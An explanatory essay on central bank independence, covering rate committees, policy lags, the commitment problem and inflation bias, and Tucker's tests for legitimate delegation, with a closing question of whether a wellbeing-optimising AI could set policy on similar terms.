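# Central bank independence as a precedent for delegating fast policy adjustment, including to AI

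## How interest-rate committees work and why they move faster than legislatures

In most rich democracies, a committee of appointed officials sets the central bank's interest rate, and elected politicians may not tell its members how to vote. This arrangement, called central bank independence, is perhaps the best-known case of democracies delegating quick, consequential decisions to unelected officials. It raises the question of whether a legislature could delegate such decisions to an AI system on similar terms.

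### The rate and the people who vote on it

A central bank issues a country's money and acts as banker to its commercial banks. Its policy rate, the interest rate it controls most directly, applies to overnight lending among institutions. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy* defines Britain's policy rate, Bank Rate, as the interest the central bank pays commercial banks on overnight deposits. The US policy rate is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend one another the balances they hold at the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The European Central Bank (ECB), which serves the countries that use the euro, sets policy mainly through the rate it pays on overnight deposits.

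The policy rate affects households indirectly. A bank that can earn 4 percent overnight at the central bank, with no risk, has little reason to lend to a shopkeeper for less. So a rise in the policy rate pushes up other short-term rates, then rates on mortgages and company loans. It also tends to lift the currency, because foreign investors want the higher return, and a stronger currency makes imports cheaper. On a variable-rate loan of £200,000, one extra percentage point costs the borrower about £2,000 a year that they cannot spend elsewhere. Firms shelve projects and hire fewer people, and weaker demand makes it harder for sellers to raise prices. A cut has the opposite effects. The Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC* describes much the same chain, from short-term rates through exchange rates, long-term rates and credit to jobs, output and prices.

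The American committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has twelve voting members: the seven members of the Board of Governors in Washington, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven regional bank presidents, who rotate yearly. The regional presidents without a vote still attend and argue. Members disagree in public. *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026) reported a 10–2 vote on October 28, 2026 to leave the rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, six days before a national election.

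Britain's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members. HM Treasury's *Candidate Brief* (2024), written to recruit one of them, lists the governor, three deputy governors, the Bank of England's chief economist and four outsiders. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, appoints the outsiders for three years and may reappoint them once. No minister or serving government official may hold an outside seat. A Treasury representative may attend meetings but has no vote. The governor proposes the policy he thinks a majority will support, each member votes, and the governor breaks a tie. Members in the minority must say what they would have preferred, and the Bank publishes the decision and the minutes together at noon the next day.

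The ECB's Governing Council is larger, with 27 members in 2026. They are six ECB executives and the governor of every national central bank in the euro area. Only 21 members can vote at any one meeting because the governors take turns voting. The council usually decides by consensus and does not publish members' individual positions.

These committees also differ in what they may decide. Instrument independence is the freedom to choose how to pursue an aim that someone else has set, and goal independence is the freedom to choose the aim itself. The Bank of England has only instrument independence. A 1998 Act requires it to keep prices stable, the government defines that as 2 percent inflation, and the committee may set whatever interest rate it thinks will meet that target but may not change the target. Congress gave the Federal Reserve two aims, maximum employment and stable prices, but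 let it choose a number for the second (it chose 2 percent inflation) and decide how to weigh one against the other. The ECB also chose its own number for the price stability that the European treaties require. Both therefore have some goal independence, though neither could replace price stability with a different aim, such as a cleaner environment.

### Quick to decide, slow to learn

A policy response to a change in the economy takes effect after two delays. The inside lag is the time officials need to see the problem and decide what to do. The outside lag is the time their decision then takes to affect the economy.

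A committee's inside lag is short. All three hold about eight scheduled rate meetings a year and can meet in between in an emergency. At the Bank of England, the cycle from the staff's first briefing to the announcement takes less than two weeks. Gerlach (2026) notes in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* that central banks tend to change rates several times in the same direction, in small steps of a quarter of a percentage point. This custom is strong enough that when Willem Buiter, an outside member of the British committee, suggested a move of 0.4 points in March 1999, the unusual size itself complicated the decision.

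The Bank of England puts the outside lag, the time a rate decision takes to have its full effect, at around 18 to 24 months. At eight meetings a year, the committee will vote another twelve to sixteen times in that period. By the end of it, energy prices will have moved, a government may have fallen, and the later votes will have had partial effects of their own, so nobody can tell from inflation alone whether the first decision was right. Members therefore have to rely on forecasts. They use a suite of economic models, but HM Treasury warns applicants that forecasting "is not a mechanical exercise" and takes a great deal of judgement. Frequent voting also doesn't guarantee a prompt result. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, acknowledged in October 2026 that US inflation had run above target for close to six years.

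Legislatures are slower than interest-rate committees to change policy, but their changes tend to affect the economy sooner. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, defended using taxes and public spending to steady the economy in *The Case Against the Case Against Discretionary Fiscal Policy* (2004). He wrote that, according to most evidence, tax and spending changes have a substantially shorter outside lag (the time a policy change takes to affect the economy) than interest-rate changes. In one simulation on the Federal Reserve's model, a sustained rise in government purchases had its peak effect on output at once. The delay in getting tax and spending changes through is partly administrative, since a tax office needs time to alter what employers withhold from pay, and partly political.

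Blinder's worst case is the American income-tax surcharge of 1968. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers wanted a tax rise in late 1965 to cool an economy that the Vietnam War was overheating. Johnson resisted, then Congress took about 18 months to act, and the surcharge became law two and a half years after the advice. Recessions typically last less than a year, so a policy delayed that long can take effect after the recession has ended, or when the economy has a different problem. But Congress has sometimes acted quickly. It moved fast on a tax cut in 1975, once the White House had finally asked for one, and it passed the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 within months even though the parties were almost evenly matched.

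### March 2020

In the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the FOMC and Congress both acted quickly, but the FOMC acted first. On March 3, 2020, it cut its rate by half a percentage point without waiting for its scheduled meeting. On Sunday, March 15, two days before that meeting was due to begin, it cut the rate by another percentage point, to a range of 0 to 0.25 percent. Within two weeks, Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief bill worth about $2.2 trillion, or a tenth of a year's national output. Senate leaders introduced the bill on March 19, and the Senate passed it 96–0 on March 25. The House approved it and the president signed it on March 27, eight days after it was introduced.

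Legislatures can therefore act fast, at least in an emergency that frightens both parties. But the Act added $600 a week to unemployment benefits only until the end of July, and the pandemic lasted longer. The two chambers disagreed over what should follow, and Congress did not enact a replacement, of $300 a week, until late December. It took five months to adjust one existing payment, after taking eight days to create it along with a great deal else. The FOMC held three scheduled meetings during those five months. It left its rate near zero each time, but it reviewed the rate at every meeting and could have changed it.

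One episode is weak evidence, and the two tasks were different. The FOMC was choosing a single number, while Congress was deciding how much the unemployed should receive and who should pay, and its members held strong, opposing views on both. Legislatures seem slow partly because their members disagree about who gets what. If a legislature delegated more than an interest rate, a faster delegate would have to settle the same disagreement or ignore it.

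### Does a faster world force the choice?

The political theorist William Scheuerman uses the theory of social acceleration to explain more generally why power moves from legislatures to bodies that can act quickly. A statute turns past experience into a general rule that officials apply to later cases, so law always lags somewhat behind events. Rules go out of date sooner as competition pushes firms to recoup their investments faster and each round of new technology speeds up economic life. In *The Economic State of Emergency* (2000), Scheuerman argued that legislatures cannot rewrite rules at that pace, so they hand broad discretion to executives and administrators.

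Scheuerman took the first half of this argument from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who wrote of the "motorization" of lawmaking, concluded that liberal democracy could not cope, and sided with the Nazis. Scheuerman accepts Schmitt's diagnosis but rejects his remedy. Historically, governments hardly ever used emergency powers to manage economic crises in the nineteenth century, but governments of left and right, in rich and poor countries, did so routinely in the twentieth. A 1974 US Senate report counted at least 470 emergency statutes in force with no time limit. Scheuerman's later *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* extended the argument to the separation of powers: constitution-makers designed the executive to act quickly and legislatures and courts to deliberate, and high speed upsets the balance between them.

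The acceleration argument only partly explains independent central banks. Most of the evidence for it concerns presidents and cabinets, the people whom central bank independence keeps out. A legislature that wanted only speed could let the finance minister set the interest rate, as Britain did until 1997, since a minister can decide in an afternoon. Acceleration may explain why parliaments delegate, but not why they use fixed terms and protection from dismissal to shield the delegate from politicians. Economists explain that shielding by the commitment problem, which is that a promise of low inflation is hard to believe when the people making it will later be tempted to break it.

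The causal claim is also loose. Scheuerman's essay leaves it to others to test whether capitalism drives the speed-up. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for research on how acceleration affects democratic problem-solving, van Kersbergen complains that the theory lacks causal and empirical precision.

The most developed reply is Saward's *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* (2015), which argues that theorists of acceleration treat the pace of politics as something that happens to a democracy, when much of it is a matter of design. Governments have also handled slow problems badly, including population ageing and climate change, so speed is not always the reason they fail. Saward's "slow democracy" would add delay where it is useful, through pauses for public comment, pilot projects, multi-stage referendums, and citizens' panels with time to hear the evidence. It would also move decisions to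 towns and self-governing associations, so that fewer of them had to wait for the national legislature.

Central banks are also on the slow side of this scheme, because their members do not face the next election and can take a longer view than politicians do. That longer view suits the delay between a rate change and its effect on inflation. A committee that votes every six weeks is aiming at inflation up to two years away.

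Saward proposes designs without testing them, and concedes that the acceleration theorists are not entirely wrong. But a recent change at the Federal Reserve supports the general point that institutions choose much of their own tempo. US law requires the FOMC to meet only four times a year and does not specify how often it must decide on rates. In October 2026 Warsh announced that it would keep eight meetings but set rates at only seven of them in 2027, and probably at six in 2028, using the others to discuss long-run strategy. The first strategy meeting will be in October 2027, according to Central Banking's *Fed designates October 2027 for its first ‘strategy-only’ meeting* (2026). In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh called the schedule "an institutional choice" that affects the quality of deliberation. Elsewhere, Indonesia's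 central bank sets policy monthly, while Switzerland's and Singapore's do so quarterly.

With fewer meetings, Gerlach explains, the rate that economic conditions call for has more time to drift from the actual rate before the committee next meets. Each rate change is then likely to be larger, and emergency changes become more likely. Gerlach expects the effect of going from eight meetings to six to be minor, partly because the FOMC could still change rates at a strategy meeting if it had to.

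Legislatures are bad at making frequent small adjustments under their usual procedures, but they have remedies besides appointing a committee. In 1959 the economist Richard Musgrave proposed that Congress write future tax changes into law in advance, along with the conditions that would trigger them, such as a fall in national output. Blinder cites the idea as one answer to political delay. Had the CARES Act tied its weekly supplement to the unemployment rate, the payment could have continued past July without another vote.

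A wellbeing-optimising AI would repeatedly adjust policy settings, such as tax rates, benefit levels or health budgets, to raise a measure of how well people's lives go. The measure might be survey answers about how satisfied people are with their lives, on a scale of 0 to 10. (One point on that scale, for one person for one year, is a WELLBY.) Such a system could cut the inside lag from weeks to minutes. It would not shorten the outside lag, because a benefit change would still take months or years to affect people's lives. A system that adjusted policy every day would therefore make hundreds of further changes before the effects of the first one appeared.

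## Why economists favour independence: the commitment problem

Economists favour taking control of interest rates away from ministers mainly because of the commitment problem. People have good reason to doubt a minister's promise of low inflation, and their doubt raises inflation even if the minister means well.

### Good decisions that add up to a bad policy

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. Suppose society would rather nobody built houses there, but would want to protect any that were built. The government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. Nobody believes it, because everyone expects it to protect the houses once families live there. So people build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The government makes the best decision available at every stage, yet gets the outcome it wanted to avoid.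 A law against building on the plain would prevent this.

Patents raise the same problem. Once a new product exists, society gains most by letting anyone copy it. But if a government cancelled patents for that reason, it would soon have few new inventions, so governments fix the length of a patent in advance.

Kydland and Prescott criticised economists who wanted to plan policy with optimal control theory, which engineers use to steer machines. At each moment, the planner picks the best action given the current state of the system. This works for a rocket because its current motion doesn't depend on what the engineers will do later, but households and firms act now on the policy they expect in the future. Kydland and Prescott showed that choosing the best action at each step can then fail, even if everyone agrees on the goal and policymakers know exactly what their actions will do. So better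 forecasts or better-intentioned politicians would not solve the problem.

### The inflation bias, step by step

Barro and Gordon (1983) used this logic in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* to explain why inflation in the United States and elsewhere had been higher than anyone wanted. Their model uses unemployment, but the argument is easier to follow in terms of output.

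Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect, πᵉ. If actual inflation, π, turns out higher, firms sell at higher prices while paying the wages they agreed, so they hire and produce more. Output above its normal level, in percent, is

b(π − πᵉ) + ε

Here b measures how strongly output responds to surprise inflation, and ε is a shock, such as a jump in the oil price, that averages zero over time. The government wants low inflation, and it wants output to be k percent above normal. It tries to minimise the cost

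½π² + ½λ(output − k)²

where λ is the weight it gives to output relative to inflation. The squares make large misses count for much more than small ones.

In Barro and Gordon's account, a government wants more than normal output because income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage some work, which leaves normal employment lower than would be best for everyone. A government that aims above normal is therefore pursuing the public's interest.

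The public settles on πᵉ first. Then the shock arrives, and the government chooses π. With expectations already fixed, each extra bit of inflation costs the government π. It also raises output by b, which is worth λb(k − output). The government stops where the two are equal:

π = λb(k − output)

People know this when they form their expectations. Shocks may prove them wrong in any one year, but they will not keep making the same mistake. On average, then, inflation equals what they expected and output is at its normal level, which is zero in these units. Putting zero into the government's equation gives

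πᵉ = λbk

Inflation bias is the extra inflation that results when the public expects policymakers to break a promise of low inflation. It does not raise average output.

Take b = 1, k = 4 and λ = 0.5. Average inflation is then 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 percent, when zero would have been best. The government cannot simply promise zero, because it would have a reason to break the promise. Suppose the public believed it, and leave shocks aside. Keeping the promise would give a loss of 4, but the government could cut the loss to 2.67 by creating 1.33 percent inflation, which would raise output by the same amount. People would foresee this and expect 1.33 percent, and the government's best choice would then rise to 1.78 percent. Expected and actual inflation match only at 2 percent, where the harm from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra output. Output is then back at normal and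 the loss is 6, so the government would have done better if it had been forced to keep its promise, with a loss of 4.

Barro and Gordon found that the bias grows when normal unemployment rises, because governments are then more tempted to reduce it. Governments also have a motive to create surprise inflation because it shrinks the real value of their debt, so a large public debt or a war raises expected inflation.

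Both papers favoured binding rules over discretion. But a rule strict enough to be believed may also stop the government from responding to shocks. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a 1986 conference paper, Rogoff considered writing a monetary rule into the constitution. He argued that its drafters could not foresee every shock and that a vague emergency clause would invite abuse. Appointing an independent central banker, who has discretion but does not face the politicians' temptation, is an attempt to keep some of that flexibility.

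### Choosing or paying the delegate

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Economists call such a person a "conservative" central banker, regardless of party. In the model, this central banker has a lower λ than society. If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the inflation bias halves from 2 points to 1.

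The drawback is that the delegate responds less to shocks. In the model, a fraction 1/(1 + λb²) of any shock remains in output after policy has responded, which is 67 percent with the government's λ and 80 percent with the delegate's. Suppose an oil-price rise would cut output by 3 percent without a policy response. The government would limit the fall to 2 percent and let inflation rise from 2 to 3 percent. The stricter delegate would accept a fall of 2.4 percent, with inflation rising from 1 to 1.6 percent.

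Rogoff showed that society's ideal delegate is stricter about inflation than society is but still gives some weight to employment. The government's own response to shocks already strikes the best available balance between inflation and employment, so a slightly stricter delegate would respond almost as well while bringing a worthwhile fall in average inflation. If a delegate cared only about inflation, giving a little weight to employment would noticeably soften recessions and add very little to the harm from inflation.

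Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed a way to avoid the trade-off. The government appoints someone who shares its preferences, rather than someone with unusual ones, and ties that person's reward to inflation. In the example, the temptation to inflate is worth λbk, or 2 units of loss, for each point of inflation. A contract that penalises the delegate by 2 units for each point cancels the temptation exactly. Because the penalty per point is the same whatever the shock, it does not change how the delegate responds to shocks.

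The table compares the average loss under these arrangements, calculated with society's λ of 0.5. It assumes that shocks typically move output by about 3 percent (a standard deviation of 3).

| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Share of a shock left in output | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government itself | 2% | 67% | 7.50 |
| A stricter delegate (λ = 0.25) | 1% | 80% | 6.12 |
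| A delegate who cares only about inflation (λ = 0) | 0% | 100% | 6.25 |
| A delegate with society's λ and Walsh's contract | 0% | 67% | 5.50 |

Few governments would tie a central banker's pay to the inflation rate. Walsh pointed out in a second paper, *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), that the threat of dismissal can create the same incentive, and that New Zealand had come close to this arrangement. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the governor of the central bank agreed a public inflation target of 0 to 2 percent, and the governor could lose the job for missing it. The agreement excused misses caused by certain shocks, including changes in world prices, natural disasters and livestock disease. The governor was free to choose how to hit the target.

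The simple contract works only if the delegate weighs inflation against jobs as society does, and Walsh warned that a more realistic economy may need penalties that vary with circumstances. He also found a reason to deny central bankers goal independence. By Rogoff's reasoning, a government gains by handing policy to someone stricter about inflation than itself. Likewise, a strict central banker would gain, by her own standards, from handing it to someone stricter still. If she can set her own objectives, she ends up giving unemployment no weight, however much the public cares about it.

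An inflation target can replace the contract, as Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. In the simple model, the government sets the target below the inflation it wants, by the amount of the bias. In the worked example, a government that wants 2 percent inflation would announce a target of zero and expect the bank to overshoot it by 2 points on average. This works in theory, but it is awkward when a central bank is judged by whether it hits its target.

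Another problem with fixed targets is that the best rate of inflation may change over the years, and the central bank may notice before the government does. Christopher Clayton and Andreas Schaab, in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets* (2025), let the bank update its own target, but only one period ahead. The bank must therefore choose next year's target before firms form their expectations for that year. If it loosens the target, expected inflation rises at once, and the bank has to take that harm into account. It could ignore the harm if it could loosen the target after firms had set their prices. In the model, this arrangement works as well as if the government had all the bank's information and could bind itself completely.

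A strict delegate does not solve every credibility problem. When interest rates are already near zero, a central bank may want to promise higher inflation later to encourage spending now, but people may doubt that it will follow through, especially if its central banker is known for hating inflation. The Swedish central bank's working paper *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* (2024) studies the bias towards falling prices that results from this doubt, alongside the older inflation bias.

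### Would politicians appoint a strict central banker?

In the theories of Rogoff and Walsh, the people who design the central bank want what is best for society. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, assume instead that the government wants to be re-elected. They find that the government still prefers a strict central banker, even stricter than society would choose.

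In this model, an incumbent appoints a central banker before anyone knows how competent the incumbent will be. Incompetent governments cause higher unemployment and, through the inflation bias, higher inflation. Voters judge the incumbent's competence from unemployment but know nothing about the challenger. Because they dislike risk, they will keep a somewhat below-average incumbent rather than elect the challenger.

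A strict central banker makes voters more likely to keep the incumbent, for two reasons. First, the banker holds down the inflation that voters would otherwise expect under a mediocre incumbent. Second, the banker does little to cushion employment if a new government turns out badly, which makes electing an unknown challenger riskier. As a result, voters tolerate worse governments, and average unemployment rises.

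Dziuda and Pflueger compared this prediction with elections in 20 rich countries from 1980 to 1998. Leaders were 7.5 percentage points more likely to win re-election where the central bank's legal mandate for price stability was one standard deviation stronger. Countries that gained a stronger mandate by joining the euro also saw larger increases in re-election rates. Dziuda and Pflueger do not call either result causal, since countries with strict mandates differ in other ways and the euro arrived alongside other reforms.

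The model also explains why politicians appoint strict central bankers and then complain about them or put pressure on them. A politician wants people to expect low inflation but, once they do, would like some surprise inflation before the vote. Ronald Reagan publicly supported Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chair known for fighting inflation, and reappointed him in 1983. But Reagan and his team had also pressed Volcker at least once not to raise rates before the 1982 midterm elections.

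### Does the bias exist, and does delegation remove it?

The derivation depends on k being above zero. In *Central Banking in a Democracy* (1996), Blinder recalled telling a conference, while he was vice chair of the Federal Reserve, that a central bank should raise total spending to the economy's capacity, "but not further". Newspapers treated this as heresy, but Blinder maintained that central banks all over the world already did this. If he was right, their k is zero, and so is λbk.

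McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, made the related theoretical argument that a central bank's average rate of money creation and its response to recessions are separate choices. It can fight recessions and still choose, without being forced, not to inflate on average.

Blinder's account deserves some weight because he had sat on the committee. But it describes officials who had long terms and protection from politicians, so it is little evidence of what a minister facing an election would do. These safeguards may be one reason central bankers do not aim for output above capacity.

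Another argument for insulation does not require k to be above zero. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, starts from the order in which the effects of a rate cut arrive. Output and jobs begin to improve within two or three months, while inflation picks up only after one or two years. An official who expects to leave office in between gets the credit and leaves the inflation to a successor. Blinder likewise compared fighting inflation to a long-term investment, because the harm comes first and the benefits later. This argument depends on impatience, and it holds even if the public never anticipates a broken promise.

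Reputation might make insulation unnecessary. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Barro and Gordon considered a policymaker who faces the same public year after year. Breaking a promise today raises expected inflation tomorrow, which can be enough to discourage cheating. The outcome is between those with full commitment and with none, and it gets worse as the policymaker cares less about the future. Rogoff thought reputation useful but fragile, since it depends on the public settling on one set of expectations among many. He suggested long terms of office to give central bankers more reason to protect their reputations.

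McCallum also objected in 1995 that a government unable to keep a promise of low inflation may be no better at keeping its promise to respect the central bank. It can rewrite the contract, change the law or dismiss the governor. He concluded that contracts "merely relocate" the problem. Rogoff had discussed a harsher version of this objection, in which the central bank is a "mere veil" and the government will override it as soon as the two seriously disagree.

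Walsh replied that changing an institution is harder than changing a policy. Amending a law may take a special majority, and even a requirement to give instructions in public makes interference embarrassing. Rogoff's argument relied on the time that hearings, debate and opposition take. People who have lent money also have every reason to block a law that would let inflation erode what borrowers owe them. The protection only has to last longer than the wage deals and loans that people agree to because of it, since surprise inflation works only on those who have already made commitments.

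So the slowness of legislatures makes it harder for them to manage a recession, but it also helps make their delegation to a central bank believable. McCallum's objection still applies where a government can override the bank quickly and easily. A central bank law there may do little to change what people expect.

### What each reason for delegating justifies

The commitment argument requires insulation from politicians, but not speed. The delegate must be able to refuse a minister's request to cut rates before an election, and the public must know this. Kydland and Prescott even suggested that Congress legislate policy rules that would take effect only after a two-year delay, so that nobody could use them to exploit expectations already formed. In the worked example, a faster delegate can respond better to ε, but πᵉ will fall only if the public trusts the delegate.

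Expertise is a different reason for independence, but by itself it supports hiring good advisers and leaving the minister to decide. In *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power*, Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2005) use a model with no commitment problem to explain why experts might also need secure jobs. An official who expects to stay has more reason to learn a complicated task. An elected politician may follow public opinion even when better private information points the other way, because a politician who defies the public and errs looks incompetent, while one who follows a mistaken public is wrong along with everyone else. The drawback of job security is that voters may be stuck with a bad expert. In the model, delegation becomes more attractive as tasks become more complex.

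Their model assumes that everyone has the same preferences, so the expert only has to work out how to achieve what everyone wants. Expertise is a much weaker reason to let officials choose the aims. Even so, the plan in *Institutions for Monetary Stability* gives the central bank control of its goals as well as its instruments, partly so that well-informed specialists set policy. Blinder rejected such an arrangement because it would give unelected technocrats too much power.

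Politicians may also delegate to avoid blame for expensive mortgages and lost jobs. That may explain much delegation, but it does not justify it, since voters gain nothing from being unable to tell whom to punish. If voters will later be glad of an unpopular decision, the commitment argument already justifies delegating it. Shifting blame also doesn't require real independence, because a minister can avoid blame by criticising the central bank in public and still keep some control by pressing it in private.

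The need for speed alone would justify delegating decisions to an official under daily political control. The official could act without waiting for a vote in the legislature, and a minister could reverse the decision the same day.

The speed argument would support using an AI that reset benefit rates every morning to optimise wellbeing, even if ministers could overrule it each day. To justify giving the system a central bank's independence, its supporters would have to identify a promise that politicians will be tempted to break, and show that people's doubts about the promise do harm. The flood plain and patent examples suggest that such promises exist outside monetary policy.

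But a system that always picked the setting that would most improve measured wellbeing in the current situation would be the step-by-step planner that Kydland and Prescott criticised. It would pay for levees once families lived on the flood plain, so people who knew how it worked would build there. Shielding the system from politicians would not solve this. The legislature would also have to stop it from breaking its own promises whenever doing so would raise measured wellbeing that day.

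## When is it legitimate to delegate to unelected officials?

The commitment problem explains what a country may gain by giving control of interest rates to officials whom politicians can't instruct. It doesn't settle whether such delegation is legitimate in a democracy, or how far it should extend. Most defenders of independence hold that delegation is compatible with democracy under certain conditions, but they disagree about which ones.

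### Why interest rates and not taxes?

Blinder worked on the White House staff before he joined the Federal Reserve, and he found that people in the two places discussed policy very differently. At the White House, a debate about a policy's merits soon turned to which interest groups would oppose it, a subject hardly anyone mentioned at the Federal Reserve. In his 1997 Foreign Affairs article *Is Government Too Political?*, Blinder asked whether more of government should work like the Federal Reserve.

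Blinder accepted the usual case for central bank independence, which is that monetary policy requires expertise, takes effect slowly and has drawbacks that come before its benefits. But he noticed that the same is largely true of tax, health and environmental policy, where elected politicians make the key decisions. This at first made him doubt the case for independence, but he then decided that the case was sound and might extend to other fields.

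Blinder argued that a field suits experts better the more it depends on technical judgement rather than values. Nobody would want scientists to decide whether to allow capital punishment, for example. The case for delegating is also stronger when good decisions require looking beyond the next election, and when a policy affects most people in similar ways, as interest rates roughly do. Blinder was less sure about policies with obvious winners and losers, such as the details of a trade agreement. Lobbying does the most damage there, which is a reason to bring in experts, but deciding who should win is a value judgement of the kind he would normally leave to politicians.

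Like monetary policy, tax policy is complex and involves long delays, so Blinder sketched an independent federal tax authority, without committing himself to it. The president would appoint its members for fixed terms and could dismiss them only for good cause. Congress would decide what to tax, whether to encourage saving or home ownership, and how much to redistribute. The authority would work out the details and publish its reasoning. Congress could either give it limited powers of its own or have it draft a complete tax package for a single yes-or-no vote.

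Blinder argued that five safeguards reconcile the Federal Reserve's independence with democracy. Congress voted to grant that independence and can vote to end it. Elected politicians set the Fed's basic goals and choose its leaders. The Fed owes the public an honest explanation of its decisions, though Blinder thought it often fell short. Finally, politicians can reverse those decisions, but should do so only in extreme circumstances.

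Blinder's precedents offer limited support for delegating tax policy. Congress once let a commission choose which military bases to close, and it has let presidents negotiate trade agreements that it may not amend, but in both cases it kept a vote on the whole package. Legislators may therefore accept expert drafting, especially when a decision will be painful, but still refuse to let an authority change tax rates between votes. Blinder also conceded that scientific evidence seldom settles a policy question and that experts have political views.

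The political scientists Berman and McNamara (1999) accepted his comparison but drew the opposite conclusion in *Bank on Democracy*, a reply in the same magazine. They wrote that monetary policy is "simply not that distinctive". Few Americans understand Social Security (the public pension scheme), and narrow lobbies try to shape it, yet elected politicians run it. They argued that anyone unwilling to hand such programmes to technocrats should let politicians control monetary policy too.

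Berman and McNamara also doubted that independence brought much economic benefit, but their main objection would stand even if it did. They held that democracy is mostly about how a society reaches its decisions, and that people will accept painful ones more readily if they can see the reasons and hold someone responsible. The new ECB worried them most because it disclosed little about its deliberations and changing its mandate required the consent of every member state. By contrast, a simple parliamentary majority could change the law governing Germany's central bank.

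A country could consistently delegate both taxes and interest rates, or neither, so consistency alone can't settle this dispute. Anyone who defends delegating only interest rates has to identify a relevant difference between the two.

### Tucker's tests for whether to delegate

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, looks for that difference in the political values of democracies as well as in economics. He begins with policy failure. Voters can remove a failed government and still trust the system that produced it. They can't vote out a central banker, so repeated failures may turn them against the system itself unless they accept the reasons for delegating.

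Tucker calls an agency independent if its officials control their own policy tools, have secure jobs, and do not depend on politicians for funding each year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, does not qualify because Congress votes on its budget annually.

In his view, expertise alone cannot justify this much protection, because experts can simply advise. A commitment problem could, but such problems run through every part of government. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker warned that relying on commitment alone could justify delegating almost everything, and cited Blinder's article as an example. He therefore added further tests. A legislature should delegate to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if all seven conditions on his list hold. Money and Banking's *Making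 Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the list, which in plainer words runs as follows:

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable, and the problem imposes a major social cost.
3. Governments have difficulty committing themselves credibly to a settled policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and outside experts can judge its performance.
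5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that shift political power.
6. Legislators can oversee how well the agency does its job and, separately, whether the whole arrangement works.
7. Society can give officials enough esteem to help keep them to the goal.

Tucker answers Blinder mainly by limiting the distributive choices that unelected officials can make. This leaves taxes and social security with politicians, even where a firmer commitment would be useful. He also requires public preferences to be stable, which excludes fields such as environmental policy. Voters are deeply divided over it, whereas hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation or more banking crises.

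The commitment argument leaves open why the delegate would keep the promise. Walsh's answer was a contract that penalises inflation. The esteem requirement offers another. Tucker, in a 2020 essay for the Cato Institute, suggests that central bankers keep to the target because they want the respect of the public and their peers. This works only if they value that respect more than short-term popularity or their next job, and if other people can tell whether they have succeeded. Success is easy to check against a target of 2 percent inflation, but not against an instruction to maintain "price stability and full employment over the medium to long term".

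### Tucker's rules for how the delegate should work

Even if a task passes these tests, Tucker requires the legislature to follow five precepts when it sets up the agency. The first concerns purpose and powers. The law must state the agency's objective and the limits of its authority in terms that legislators understand and the public can broadly follow. It must rank multiple objectives, so that officials never sacrifice a higher one for a lower one. Officials need secure jobs and control of their policy tools, but they may not create criminal offences, impose ruinous fines, or restrict people's freedom more than the objective requires. If politicians keep the power to override the agency, that power must be explicit in the law and used openly.

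His precept on procedures calls for a committee whose members deliberate and have one vote each. They should serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill the committee with allies. If an agency both writes rules and judges individual cases, it should keep the two jobs partly separate.

The agency should also publish operating principles that explain how it plans to use its discretion. Transparency, the fourth precept, means giving legislators enough information to judge the officials' performance separately from the design of the arrangement. This includes publishing data that let outsiders check forecasts against outcomes.

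Tucker's last precept covers emergencies. The law should establish in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers in a disaster, and only elected politicians may extend those powers. If a measure is legal but nobody imagined it when the law passed, officials should try to consult elected representatives before using it. Tucker thinks the ECB should have done this.

He adds that an agency should take on several missions only if they are closely connected, each passes the tests, and combining them produces materially better results. Each mission then needs its own committee, and most of that committee's members should serve on no other. Officials should also stay out of public debates unrelated to their mandate.

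### Interest rates and bank supervision

Britain's interest-rate policy easily passes most of these tests. Its goal is a single number, low inflation has wide support, and many economists outside the Bank of England assess the Bank's decisions. The Federal Reserve fits less well because the law does not rank its two goals. Money and Banking still considers the Fed's interest-rate decisions reasonably easy to monitor, because the Fed has interpreted its mandate with a focus on low and stable inflation.

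Another of Tucker's arguments applies only to money. Creating money can work like a tax, because surprise inflation reduces the value of what the government owes. A president or finance minister who controlled the money supply could therefore raise revenue without asking the legislature, whose consent to taxation is one of the oldest checks on executive power. In his Cato Institute essay, Tucker concludes that the elected executive is the last body that should hold this power. This is a real difference between money and taxes, but it does not rule out control by a committee of the legislature, which Tucker lists as an alternative.

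Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that the case for independence had weakened because inflation was now too low rather than too high. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to keep interest rates as low as the recovery after 2008 needed, because low rates were unpopular with savers, who tend to vote. He added that people would not have trusted politicians to resist inflating away the public debt. Inflation has since returned, which removes part of Summers's objection. But Summers also argued that central banks had moved closer to decisions usually left to elected politicians, such as who gets credit, and that point still stands.

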